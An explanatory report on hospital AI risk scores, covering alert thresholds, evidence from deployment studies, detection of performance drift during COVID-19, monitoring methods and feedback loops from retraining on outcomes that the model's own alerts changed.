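| Staff time | 139 hours | 29 hours |

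The higher threshold saves 662 checks and misses 26 more cases. The alerts that it removes therefore had a PPV of about 4%, lower than the 6% average for all alerts at threshold 41. Put the other way, each additional case that the lower threshold catches costs about 25 checks, or a little over four hours of work. (The underlying percentages probably count individual scores, because the prevalence they imply is lower than the share of patients who went to intensive care at most of those hospitals. The system may therefore catch at a later score some of the patients it misses at an earlier one.)

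The table's figures also depend on staff answering every alert. Alert fatigue can erase the lower threshold's advantage. Of the 100 cases, the alerts flag 24 at threshold 54 and 50 at threshold 41. If staff acted on 90% of alerts at the higher threshold but only 40% at the lower one, they would reach about 22 cases at the higher threshold and 20 at the lower. The lower threshold helps more patients only if staff respond to its alerts more than 48% as often as they would at the higher one.

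Muting repeat alerts mostly affects the patients at greatest risk, though it seems to do less harm because staff already know about the patient. In Philadelphia, children who went on to have an emergency set off an average of one alert a day. Each alert muted the system for 12 hours, so it was silent for roughly half of their stay, compared with about 8% of the time for other children.

Suppose 100 of the high-risk children suddenly get worse at random moments, each two hours before a crisis. About 50 would be in a muted period, and for about 42 of those the muting would last until after the crisis. Staff would have had an earlier alert about those 42, but no message that anything had changed. A standard evaluation would not record this problem, because Tweedy and colleagues counted an emergency as detected if any alert came in the preceding 1 to 24 hours. In the silent trial near Boston,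 sepsis alerts also became less accurate when the researchers simulated muting.

Muting rules differ between hospitals. Duke's health innovation institute, DIHI, describes a deterioration model at Duke's hospitals that pages staff and then mutes that patient's notifications for six hours. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, also blocks alerts for patients already receiving intensive or comfort care. That seems a safer way to cut alerts than a long mute, since staff are already watching the first group closely and have agreed on different goals for the second. Hospitals could also lift the mute when a patient's score rises quickly.

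### The Deterioration Index at other hospitals

Hundreds of hospitals have adopted the Deterioration Index since Epic released it in 2017. Unlike Epic's original sepsis model, the index has performed about as well in outside tests as the company reported. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies covering 542,983 hospital encounters and found an AUROC of 0.79, compared with an average of 0.80 in Epic's own results from three sites.

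Results varied widely around the average, from 0.63 among 500 patients with COVID-19 to 0.85 at one of the Yale New Haven hospitals. Another hospital in that group had a result of 0.72. Patel and colleagues calculated that 97% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance.

The threshold isn't settled either. Stanford used 65 and RWJBarnabas used 60. In a test at the University of California, San Diego, a threshold of 60 caught 30% of cases with a PPV of 16%, or about six checks for each true case. Patel and colleagues also left out studies that focused on what happened after staff acted on the scores, so their review can't show whether the index helps patients.

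### Who receives the alert

An alert can identify high-risk patients without improving their outcomes. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested automatic alerts on general medical wards. Of the patients who triggered an alert, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of those who did not. Yet alerted patients whose nurses were notified were just as likely to die or go to intensive care as alerted patients in the control group.

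Some of the same researchers then sent the alerts to a rapid response team, critical care staff who visit patients on ordinary wards. Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, randomised 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. In one group the team received the alerts, and in the other the system hid them. The rates of transfer to intensive care were almost identical, at 17.8% and 18.2%. But with so few patients, the margin of error was about six percentage points in either direction, so the trial could have missed a useful effect.

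Stanford had better results with alerts that went to the nurse and the physician together. Gallo and colleagues used regression discontinuity to study 9,938 patients on four general medicine units in 2021 and 2022. The alert threshold was 65, so a patient who scored 66 set off an alert while one who scored 64 did not, though the two were almost equally sick. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the most likely cause is the alert and the staff's response to it. The rate of escalations, meaning rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests, was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert.

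This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of alerted patients with others, although it applies only to patients near the threshold. The outcome is harder to interpret. Rapid response calls could fall even if patients fare no better, because a nurse and physician who have just met about a patient may not need to call the team. Other hospitals count more escalation as progress. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that, in a non-randomised study, patients were 43% more likely to have their care escalated with real-time alerts, and less likely to die. Escalation can be a sign of harm or of prompt care, so deaths are a better basis for comparison.

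#### Screening by remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor scores patients every hour, and nurses at another location review the alerts so that ward staff don't have to. Suppose 100 alerts include 10 true cases, and a remote nurse dismisses 60 of the 90 false alerts and, by mistake, one of the true ones. The ward then receives 39 alerts, nine of them true, so the PPV of the alerts its staff see rises from 10% to 23%. The remote nurse still has to check all 100 alerts, but most of them no longer interrupt ward nurses.

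Escobar and colleagues published the main evaluation in 2020, and Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The evaluation covered 43,949 hospitalisations that triggered an alert at 19 hospitals, which introduced the system at different times. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), or about three fewer per 1,000 patients. Hospitals still waiting for the system served as the comparison, so a general improvement in care over those years would not explain the result.

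However, the hospitals did not adopt the system in random order, and it came with new staff and routines. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, argue that nobody has separated the model's contribution from the effects of those changes. Some of these researchers work for a company that sells a rival product, but they are right about this. The evidence supports using the model, staff and routines together, and a hospital that buys only the model should not expect the same benefit.

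#### Automatic calls to a rapid response team

At RWJBarnabas, a Deterioration Index score above 60 triggers an alert to the rapid response team's phones. The alert includes the main reason for the score, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and the health system piloted the approach at one hospital in May 2023 before extending it. Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. In-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the rollout, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

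The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so part of the original difference came from treating less sick patients. The adjusted fall corresponds to about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, while the team visited about 12 more patients per 100. If the alerts caused the whole improvement, staff prevented a death for roughly every four additional patients visited. That would be a remarkable result, even allowing for earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway. The researchers attribute the benefit to alerts, staff education and greater awareness together.

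The way the study selected patients could also have lowered the death rate. Patients count as high-risk if their score passes 60. If staff take vital signs more often because they know about the index, the software has more chances to record a high score, and more patients with brief, harmless spikes enter the high-risk group. The group's death rate then falls even if nobody's care improves. Early treatment could have the opposite effect by keeping some patients below 60 and leaving a sicker group above it. Comparing deaths among all inpatients would avoid both problems. Hospital deaths also exclude patients who leave for a hospice, and a visit from critical care staff can prompt that decision. The Kaiser evaluation counted deaths within 30 days instead.

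Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, which eases the worry that automatic calls would fill intensive care units. Pennic treats the result as proof that earlier visits prevent unnecessary intensive care, but a comparison of two periods can't prove that.

#### Sharing the nurse's concern

The strongest favourable result comes from CONCERN, a system that measures how closely nurses watch a patient. Worried nurses tend to check on patients more often and at unusual times. The software turns those patterns into an hourly risk score for the whole care team, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

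Epic's first sepsis model also detected clinicians' suspicions, but it alerted the doctors who already had them, whereas CONCERN alerts a nurse's colleagues to a worry they may not share.

A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, so that either all the staff on a unit had CONCERN scores or none did. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Randomisation makes this much better evidence than the comparisons at Kaiser or RWJBarnabas. Still, a 42% difference in the raw death rate is very large for a system that only displays a score, and another trial elsewhere would show whether hospitals can count on a similar benefit.

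Other randomised evidence is less encouraging. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials of several kinds of monitoring. For systems based on predictive models, the estimated odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a credible interval from 0.61 to 2.31, which includes both a large benefit and a doubling of the odds. The mortality analysis contained only 13,716 observations, too few to have included the CONCERN trial, so it is weak evidence against that trial's findings.

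*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, suggests that alerts sent straight to physicians can also work. The software analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the physician if it predicted a high risk of death. In the alert group, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, significantly fewer than in the control group. The warning came from a single test, so it probably interrupted physicians less often than a score that changes throughout a stay would.

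### Comparing answered and unanswered alerts

DeepCARS, made by the Korean company VUNO, predicts cardiac arrest from four routine vital signs. Park and colleagues tested it at Inha University Hospital in 2023, where it issued alerts for 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions. The researchers grouped the patients by whether clinicians reassessed or treated them within 24 hours, rather than randomising them.

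Staff answered 1,409 alerts, or 48%. There were 15 cardiac arrests in that group and 31 among the 1,497 patients whose alerts went unanswered. After adjustment, the risk of cardiac arrest was 46% lower in the answered group (95% confidence interval 12% to 80%). Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that acting on the alerts helped.

The grouping can produce such a difference even if responding does nothing. A patient who sets off an alert at 2:00 and has a cardiac arrest at 4:00, before anyone has reviewed the case, goes into the unanswered group. Someone who stays stable until a doctor arrives at 9:00 goes into the answered group. Patients are counted as answered only if they get through the wait without an arrest, so by definition that group has no arrests during the wait. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

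At the answered group's rate of 1.06%, the unanswered patients would have had about 16 arrests instead of 31. If the other 15 happened before staff had a chance to respond, sorting patients by whether their alerts were answered could account for the whole difference between the groups. The survival curves have a related flaw, since the clock started at the response for answered patients but at the alert for everyone else.

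Staffing differed too. The rapid response team worked from 7:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, about a third of the week, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that many of the patients whose alerts went unanswered came in outside those hours. A hospital with fewer staff at night may have more arrests then for reasons unrelated to alerts. Patients with unanswered alerts were also older and had worse vital signs on admission, although patients with answered alerts looked slightly sicker when the alert came.

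The researchers adjusted for age, department, admission score and day of the week, and matched similar patients in the two groups. Neither step removes immortal time bias, which comes from how they formed the groups. They also found that arrests and deaths were ten times more common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours than within four. Delay may well be harmful, but staff may have responded at hour 20 because the patient was by then visibly getting worse.

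A fairer analysis of the same data would start follow-up for everyone 24 hours after the alert and exclude patients who had an arrest before then. A randomised trial would be better still, and one that randomises the order of introduction is under way at several Korean hospitals.

An evaluation of TREWS, a sepsis alert at five American hospitals, compared patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed with patients whose alert nobody had confirmed. In their review, Taj and colleagues declined to pool its mortality result with that of another sepsis study, partly because clinicians' behaviour after the alert determined which group a patient was in. Of the four studies in the review that reported fewer deaths, three were not randomised.

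### Following an alert too readily

Patients can be harmed when staff follow alerts as well as when staff have learned to ignore them. In the Nevada emergency department where Adam Hart refused to start fluids for a woman with a dialysis catheter, the danger was overtreatment. The sepsis flag may have been correct. A more accurate model would not have removed the danger, because a sepsis score doesn't measure whether fluids are safe for a particular patient.

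Because the order came from the charge nurse, questioning the software also meant arguing with a superior. Staff with less experience or confidence might have started the fluids.

Efforts to reduce alert fatigue can make deference to alerts worse. A hospital worried that staff ignore alerts may require them to respond, and the consequences depend on the response required. At a PPV of 6%, requiring staff to examine every flagged patient produces about 16 unnecessary examinations for each useful one, and requiring them to treat every flagged patient produces unnecessary treatments in the same ratio. Patel and colleagues list needless tests, antibiotics and transfers to intensive care among the possible harms of false alarms.

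Stanford required a conversation but no particular treatment. RWJBarnabas sends critical care staff to look at the patient, and its formal guideline describes AI tools as an aid to physicians, not a replacement for them, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Both arrangements make alerts harder to ignore but leave treatment decisions to someone who has seen the patient. Hospitals also need to measure compliance carefully, because one that counted only whether staff gave fluids after a sepsis flag would have recorded Hart's refusal as a failure.

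## Sepsis alerts in spring 2020 and the problem of unnoticed drift

A hospital that plans its staffing around a steady number of alerts can see that number change within weeks. In early 2020, Michigan Medicine was running version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model on its wards with an alert threshold of 6. As COVID-19 patients began to arrive, the hospital cancelled elective surgery to make room for them. Nurses then reported a sharp rise in sepsis alerts. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's AI committee, as saying that the levels "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

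The hospital acted on the nurses' complaints before anyone knew why the alerts had multiplied. This was sensible, because the extra alerts burdened the nurses whatever had caused them.

### Alerts at 24 hospitals

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined whether the nurses' impression was right and whether other hospitals had the same problem. They counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 everywhere, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

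| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts. The number of alerts was still rising two weeks later.

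Cancelled operations explain part of the change. Patients who come in for planned surgery are mostly stable, so their absence raises the share of patients with alerts, but it can't raise the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before, equal to 14% of patients. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than the usual ones, or whom the model scored higher for some other reason.

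Wong and colleagues did not check the alerts against diagnoses, so their counts can't show whether the model became less accurate. It may have been right more often than before. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or went to intensive care, and a group that sick should produce more true alerts as well as more false ones. The model may also have mistaken COVID-19 for bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, treats this explanation as settled, calling the alerts spurious and attributing them to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That is plausible, but the alert counts are equally consistent with a model that was correctly flagging very sick patients.

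Hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection, so even a correct warning about a patient with severe COVID-19 could prompt the wrong response.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change in patients, practice or data after deployment that alters a model's accuracy. A model learns from past patients how a set of measurements, x, relates to an outcome, y. The pattern in those past records has two parts:

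P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes which patients the hospital sees, and P(y | x) is the chance of outcome y for a patient with measurements x. Either can change, and so can the way staff and machines record x.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center has a model that estimates the risk that a patient will consider or attempt suicide within 30 days. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked it month by month. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population, and the number rose to 136. The model still performed about as well for the original kind of patient, at 22 screened per true case, but most of the people it now flagged were at much lower risk.

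One kind of drift is a change in the relation between signs and outcome. If the letter's account of spring 2020 is right, a feverish patient was suddenly less likely to have bacterial sepsis than the model's training data suggested. A slower and better-measured example comes from models of kidney injury built on 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues recount that the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% by 2012, and that the models overestimated the risk more each year, while their AUROC stayed near 0.75. Patients also grew older and took more medications, so this drift was probably mixed with drift in the patient population, as it often is.

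Suppose a laboratory renames its "lactate" field "lactate, venous", but the sepsis model still looks for the old name. The model finds no result and treats the test as if nobody had ordered it, so a patient with a dangerous lactate level gets the same score as if they had never been tested. Hospitals can easily create such mismatches. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, even institutions that share a standard coding system may give equivalent laboratory tests different codes.

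Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a real case in which a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. The researchers fixed the problem by changing how they fed data to the model.

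Changes in how diagnoses are recorded can also affect the outcome that a hospital uses to judge a model. When Medicare introduced new sepsis billing codes, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the recorded death rate fell. If a hospital had checked a sepsis model against billing codes from before and after that date, the results would have reflected the new codes as much as the model's performance.

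### Why drift usually goes unnoticed

Michigan's nurses noticed the problem because the software interrupted them too often. Drift that makes a model flag too few patients is harder to notice, because staff don't see the alerts that are missing.

Cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania use a model that predicts death within 180 days and prompts oncologists to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients whose risk is 10% or more. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, found that its false negative rate, the share of deaths within 180 days that it missed, rose from 41.0% before the pandemic to 57.5% between June and December 2020. Overall mortality was similar in the two periods.

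The model relied on records from the previous six months, and patients were having fewer blood tests and more video appointments. The share of appointments with no recent laboratory result rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. Patients without a recent result had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for everyone else. Some of them were healthier, but a very ill patient who had stayed away from the clinic to avoid infection could get a similarly low score, and the oncologist would get no prompt.

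A routine check uncovered the decline, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, and Parikh said the tool had failed to prompt doctors hundreds of times. The exact size of the decline is uncertain, because the magazine reports a drop of 7 percentage points without naming the measure, and that figure is well below the 16.5-point rise in missed cases.

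A deployed model can also get worse while its usual statistics look normal. The Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million people for their risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 with the original weights. Among veterans in the top tenth of risk, PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the researchers estimated 18,288 additional false positives. AUROC and overall accuracy barely changed.

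Most of that decline could have happened without any change in the model's ability to rank patients. The share of veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, partly because fewer people went to hospital during the pandemic. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their 2016 levels, that change alone would have lowered PPV to about 14.9%. The decline in PPV still affected decisions. One of the agency's quality measures is the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which focuses on comfort and symptoms. That share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, while the proportion of those patients who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

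Hospitals also learn outcomes late. If the Pennsylvania model scores a patient on 1 January, nobody can be sure until the end of June whether the prediction was right. Sepsis develops within days, but confirming it may require a chart review or the billing codes assigned after discharge.

Often nobody is responsible for checking for drift. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and legal experts. Nearly all knew that models degrade, but none described a well-resourced plan for maintaining them. One recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through personal contacts, so the sample can't show how common such neglect is. Still,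 many interviewees worked at large academic centres, which should be better equipped for monitoring than most hospitals. Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals may also neglect monitoring because they may escape liability for harms they never knew about.

### Tracking inputs and alert rates

The quickest check is to count a model's inputs and outputs, which requires no outcome data. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that depended on the numerical result of a blood test for autoimmune disease. In December 2023, part of the laboratory's machine broke. An outside laboratory took over the testing and returned results as PDFs. Staff scanned these into the record, but the alert could not read them. The team saw in its daily report that no new patients were coming through, and learned the cause the same day. The repair took about eight weeks,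 during which staff processed by hand 305 patients who could have been missed without the daily count.

A hospital also has to choose the right measure to track. One week after the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had 911 sepsis alerts a day, well within their earlier range of 863 to 983. But the share of patients with an alert was 10.6%, higher than in any of the previous weeks. A chart of the share would have shown the change about a week earlier than a chart of the total.

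Neither chart would have worked for the veterans' score. The agency converts each predicted risk to a percentile and flags the top tenth, so it flags about 10% of patients every year no matter how inaccurate the predictions are.

Input checks are fast but raise false alarms, because hospital data change constantly for harmless reasons. One person interviewed by Owens and colleagues said that predictions "always" drift, with the season and even the day of the week. Testing many inputs separately raises more false alarms. For a model with 91 inputs, daily tests of each input at a significance level of 0.01 would produce nearly one false alarm a day by chance alone if the inputs were independent.

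In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used a single combined test to monitor a model that predicts death in hospital from 91 inputs. They simulated its use on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The test compared the pattern of the model's outputs over the latest 14 days with that in earlier data, without needing to know who had died. It detected a shift in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 wave, that did not show up when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with the time before it.

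The test also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. These changes did affect accuracy for some patients. After the D-dimer change, the AUROC fell by 0.16 among people with digestive diseases. It is hard to guess in advance which changes will matter. An upgrade to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, caused no detectable shift, although the 2021 letter lists that kind of upgrade as a typical hazard.

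### Tracking calibration

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can compare the number of cases with the number the model predicted. Davis and colleagues did this each month for LACE+, a model of readmission within 30 days that Vanderbilt had calibrated to its own patients. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no clear trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall. A fall could mean that the model had started to overestimate risk or that the hospital had got better at preventing readmissions, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which. Errors can also cancel out in the ratio, for example when predicted risks are too high for healthy patients and too low for sick ones.

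The AUROC is a poor substitute for monitoring PPV and sensitivity directly. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports that the balance between PPV and sensitivity worsened drastically in models that predicted death after surgery at one hospital, while the AUROC of some of these models hardly changed.

Monthly ratios also jump around by chance, so a small lasting change is easy to miss. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small discrepancies until they are too large to ignore. Each week the hospital takes the number of observed cases, subtracts the number predicted and a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

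new total = max(0, old total + observed − predicted − allowance)

The chart raises an alarm if the total passes a set limit. In this invented example, a model predicts 20 deaths a week, the allowance is 2 and the limit is 8. From week 4, the true average rises to 25.

| Week | Predicted | Observed | Observed − predicted − 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | −4 | 0 |
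| 3 | 20 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 20 | 23 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 20 | 26 | 4 | 10 |

The alarm comes in week 7. No single week looks unusual, because chance alone would often produce anything from 11 to 29 deaths. (This chart catches only a model that predicts too few deaths. To catch one that predicts too many, the hospital needs a second chart with the signs reversed.)

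Setting the limit involves the same compromise as setting an alert threshold. A limit of 8 gives a false alarm roughly every six months when weekly deaths vary only by chance, and takes three or four weeks on average to detect the change. A limit of 20 gives a false alarm roughly every six years but takes seven or eight weeks to detect the change. If the model predicts death within 180 days, the six-month wait for outcomes adds to either delay.

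| Method | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and alert rates | Same day for a broken data feed, up to about two weeks for a subtler shift | Frequent, from seasons, weekdays and harmless changes in patients |
| Monthly observed-to-expected ratio | Time until outcomes are known, plus a month or more | Common at small hospitals, where monthly numbers vary widely by chance |
| CUSUM on outcomes | Time until outcomes are known, plus three to eight weeks in the example | Every six months to six years in the example, depending on the limit |

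Each false alarm takes staff time to investigate. Scientific American reports that auditing two models at Stanford for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, an average of 57.5 hours per model. If every false alarm led to an audit that long, two false alarms a year for each of 20 models would take about 2,300 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a year. Most alarms should need much less time, but a small hospital may not have even one person to spare.

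Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, ran a more elaborate CUSUM on past records for a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The CUSUM raised an alarm during the pandemic. Its limit adjusts as data accumulate. Much of the paper deals with the further complication that doctors may treat high-risk patients and so prevent the outcome. Few hospitals seem to run anything comparable. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, could cite only a few reports of such monitoring in operation.

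### Whether to retrain automatically

A hospital that finds drift can repair the data, recalibrate the model or retrain it on newer records. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without changing how patients rank, for instance by lowering every risk when a condition becomes rarer. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, such as the spread of telephone and video appointments. They add that recalibration may not suit the veterans' score, which is a percentile and so depends only on how patients rank.

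There is a good case for updating models. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) tested several sepsis models on a decade of records from a public dataset. In the worst case, the researchers' imitation of Epic's commercial model, built from the same inputs, fell from an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.53. The veterans' score, by contrast, hardly drifted between 2016 and 2018. Models don't all degrade at the same rate, which is a reason to update them when monitoring shows a need instead of on a fixed schedule.

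The Toronto results support this. Updating the model when the software detected a shift worked better than updating it at regular intervals, and better than leaving it alone during the pandemic. But the published gain over the unchanged model, 0.44 in AUROC, is hard to believe. A gain that large would require an almost useless model to become almost perfect, and the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the patient groups with reported results. The finding that updating helped is more credible than the reported size of the gain. In Feng and colleagues' study too, a continually retrained version of the nausea model stayed well calibrated through the pandemic.

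Both results come from replaying old records. Neither shows that patients fare better when a hospital lets software retrain itself, and automatic retraining brings risks of its own:

- The model may learn too much from a brief period. Subasri and colleagues found that training for too long on new data made their model forget older patterns and overfit, meaning that it learned quirks of the recent patients. A sepsis model retrained on April 2020 could have been wrong again by July.
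- Retraining can hide a fault. If the laboratory has renamed its lactate field, a retrained model learns to do without lactate. Its measured accuracy may partly recover, and nobody restores the missing data.
- An alert threshold may no longer suit the new scores. The right threshold for version 2 of Epic's model already differs widely between hospitals, and retraining at one hospital could shift its scores in the same way.
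- New records may reflect the model's own influence, because staff have treated the patients it flagged.

Many hospitals cannot correct a drifting model themselves. Davis and colleagues point out that vendors' licences may forbid local recalibration or retraining, so a hospital that finds drift can only switch the model off or wait for an update. Version 2 of the sepsis model allows local training, but it doesn't update itself. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham without changing it after training. They had trained it on patients seen between January and May 2023, so the training data included no autumn patients.

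Automatic detection of drift, followed by a human decision about how to respond, seems best on present evidence. Staff would first look for a broken data feed, then recalibrate or retrain the model if the change is real and likely to last. They could run the new version silently beside the old one before switching, much as *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends for a model's first introduction. This process takes weeks, so a hospital also needs to be able to turn alerts off at once, as Michigan did.

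## Risk scores and no-show predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Hospitals retrain a model as their patients change, but the newest records include the effects of the model's own alerts. When a high score leads a doctor to start treatment and the patient never develops the complication, the record shows alarming measurements followed by a good outcome. A model trained on enough such records will underestimate the risk to similar patients. This is a feedback loop, in which acting on predictions changes the outcomes or data that a hospital later uses to judge or retrain the model.

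Feedback loops can make a model look worse or better than it is. In a self-defeating loop, staff treat patients with high risk scores, the treatment works, and a good model looks wrong because the predicted events never happen. In a self-fulfilling loop, staff withhold care from patients with a poor predicted outcome. Those patients then do badly, and the model looks right even if the care would have helped them.

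### How retraining can switch off a good model

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients a year, each with a 20% risk of some complication. Staff treat 80% of them, and the treatment halves the risk. The complication rate in the records is then:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

Without the alerts, 200 of these patients would have had the complication, but only 120 did. The alerts prevented 80 complications, yet PPV fell from 20% to 12%, and the number needed to evaluate rose from five to about eight. A hospital that charts observed cases against predicted ones will conclude that the model overestimates risk.

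If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will predict a 12% risk for the same kind of patient. If the alert threshold is 15%, these patients no longer trigger alerts, staff stop treating them early, and the rate returns to 20%. The alerts then resume after the next retraining.

| Year | Predicted risk | Alerts | Complications per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | On | 120 |
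| 2 | 12% | Off | 200 |
| 3 | 20% | On | 120 |
| 4 | 12% | Off | 200 |

Each year's model fits the previous year's data but predicts the current year badly. Training on all past years together only delays the problem. If the hospital starts with one year of records from before the alerts, the average across all its records falls to 16% after one year of alerts and 14.7% after two, and the alerts then stop.

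*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis could change the outcome it predicts. If doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the treatment prevents the drop in blood pressure, the prediction looks like a false alarm. The models that prompt the most effective treatment may therefore have the worst measured accuracy, and clinicians may stop trusting them.

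The Toronto and nausea studies could not have run into this problem because they replayed old records, so the updated models did not affect anyone's care.

### When withheld care makes a model look right

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the self-fulfilling loop with ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so she doesn't get ECMO, and she dies. Other transplant patients are also denied ECMO and die, and after retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for every transplant patient. If ECMO technology improves, the hospital won't learn that transplant patients could now survive, because none of them receive it.

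Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can be accurate after deployment and still cause this kind of harm. Their main example is a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It reserves the treatment for the patients with the longest predicted survival, which a model predicts from how fast the tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, but they also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore keeps treating people with slow-growing tumours, who gain nothing, and stops treating people with fast-growing tumours, who would benefit.

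These invented figures, for 100 patients of each kind, show what happens to the model's accuracy.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour: alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour: alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the outcomes of the two groups are now further apart.

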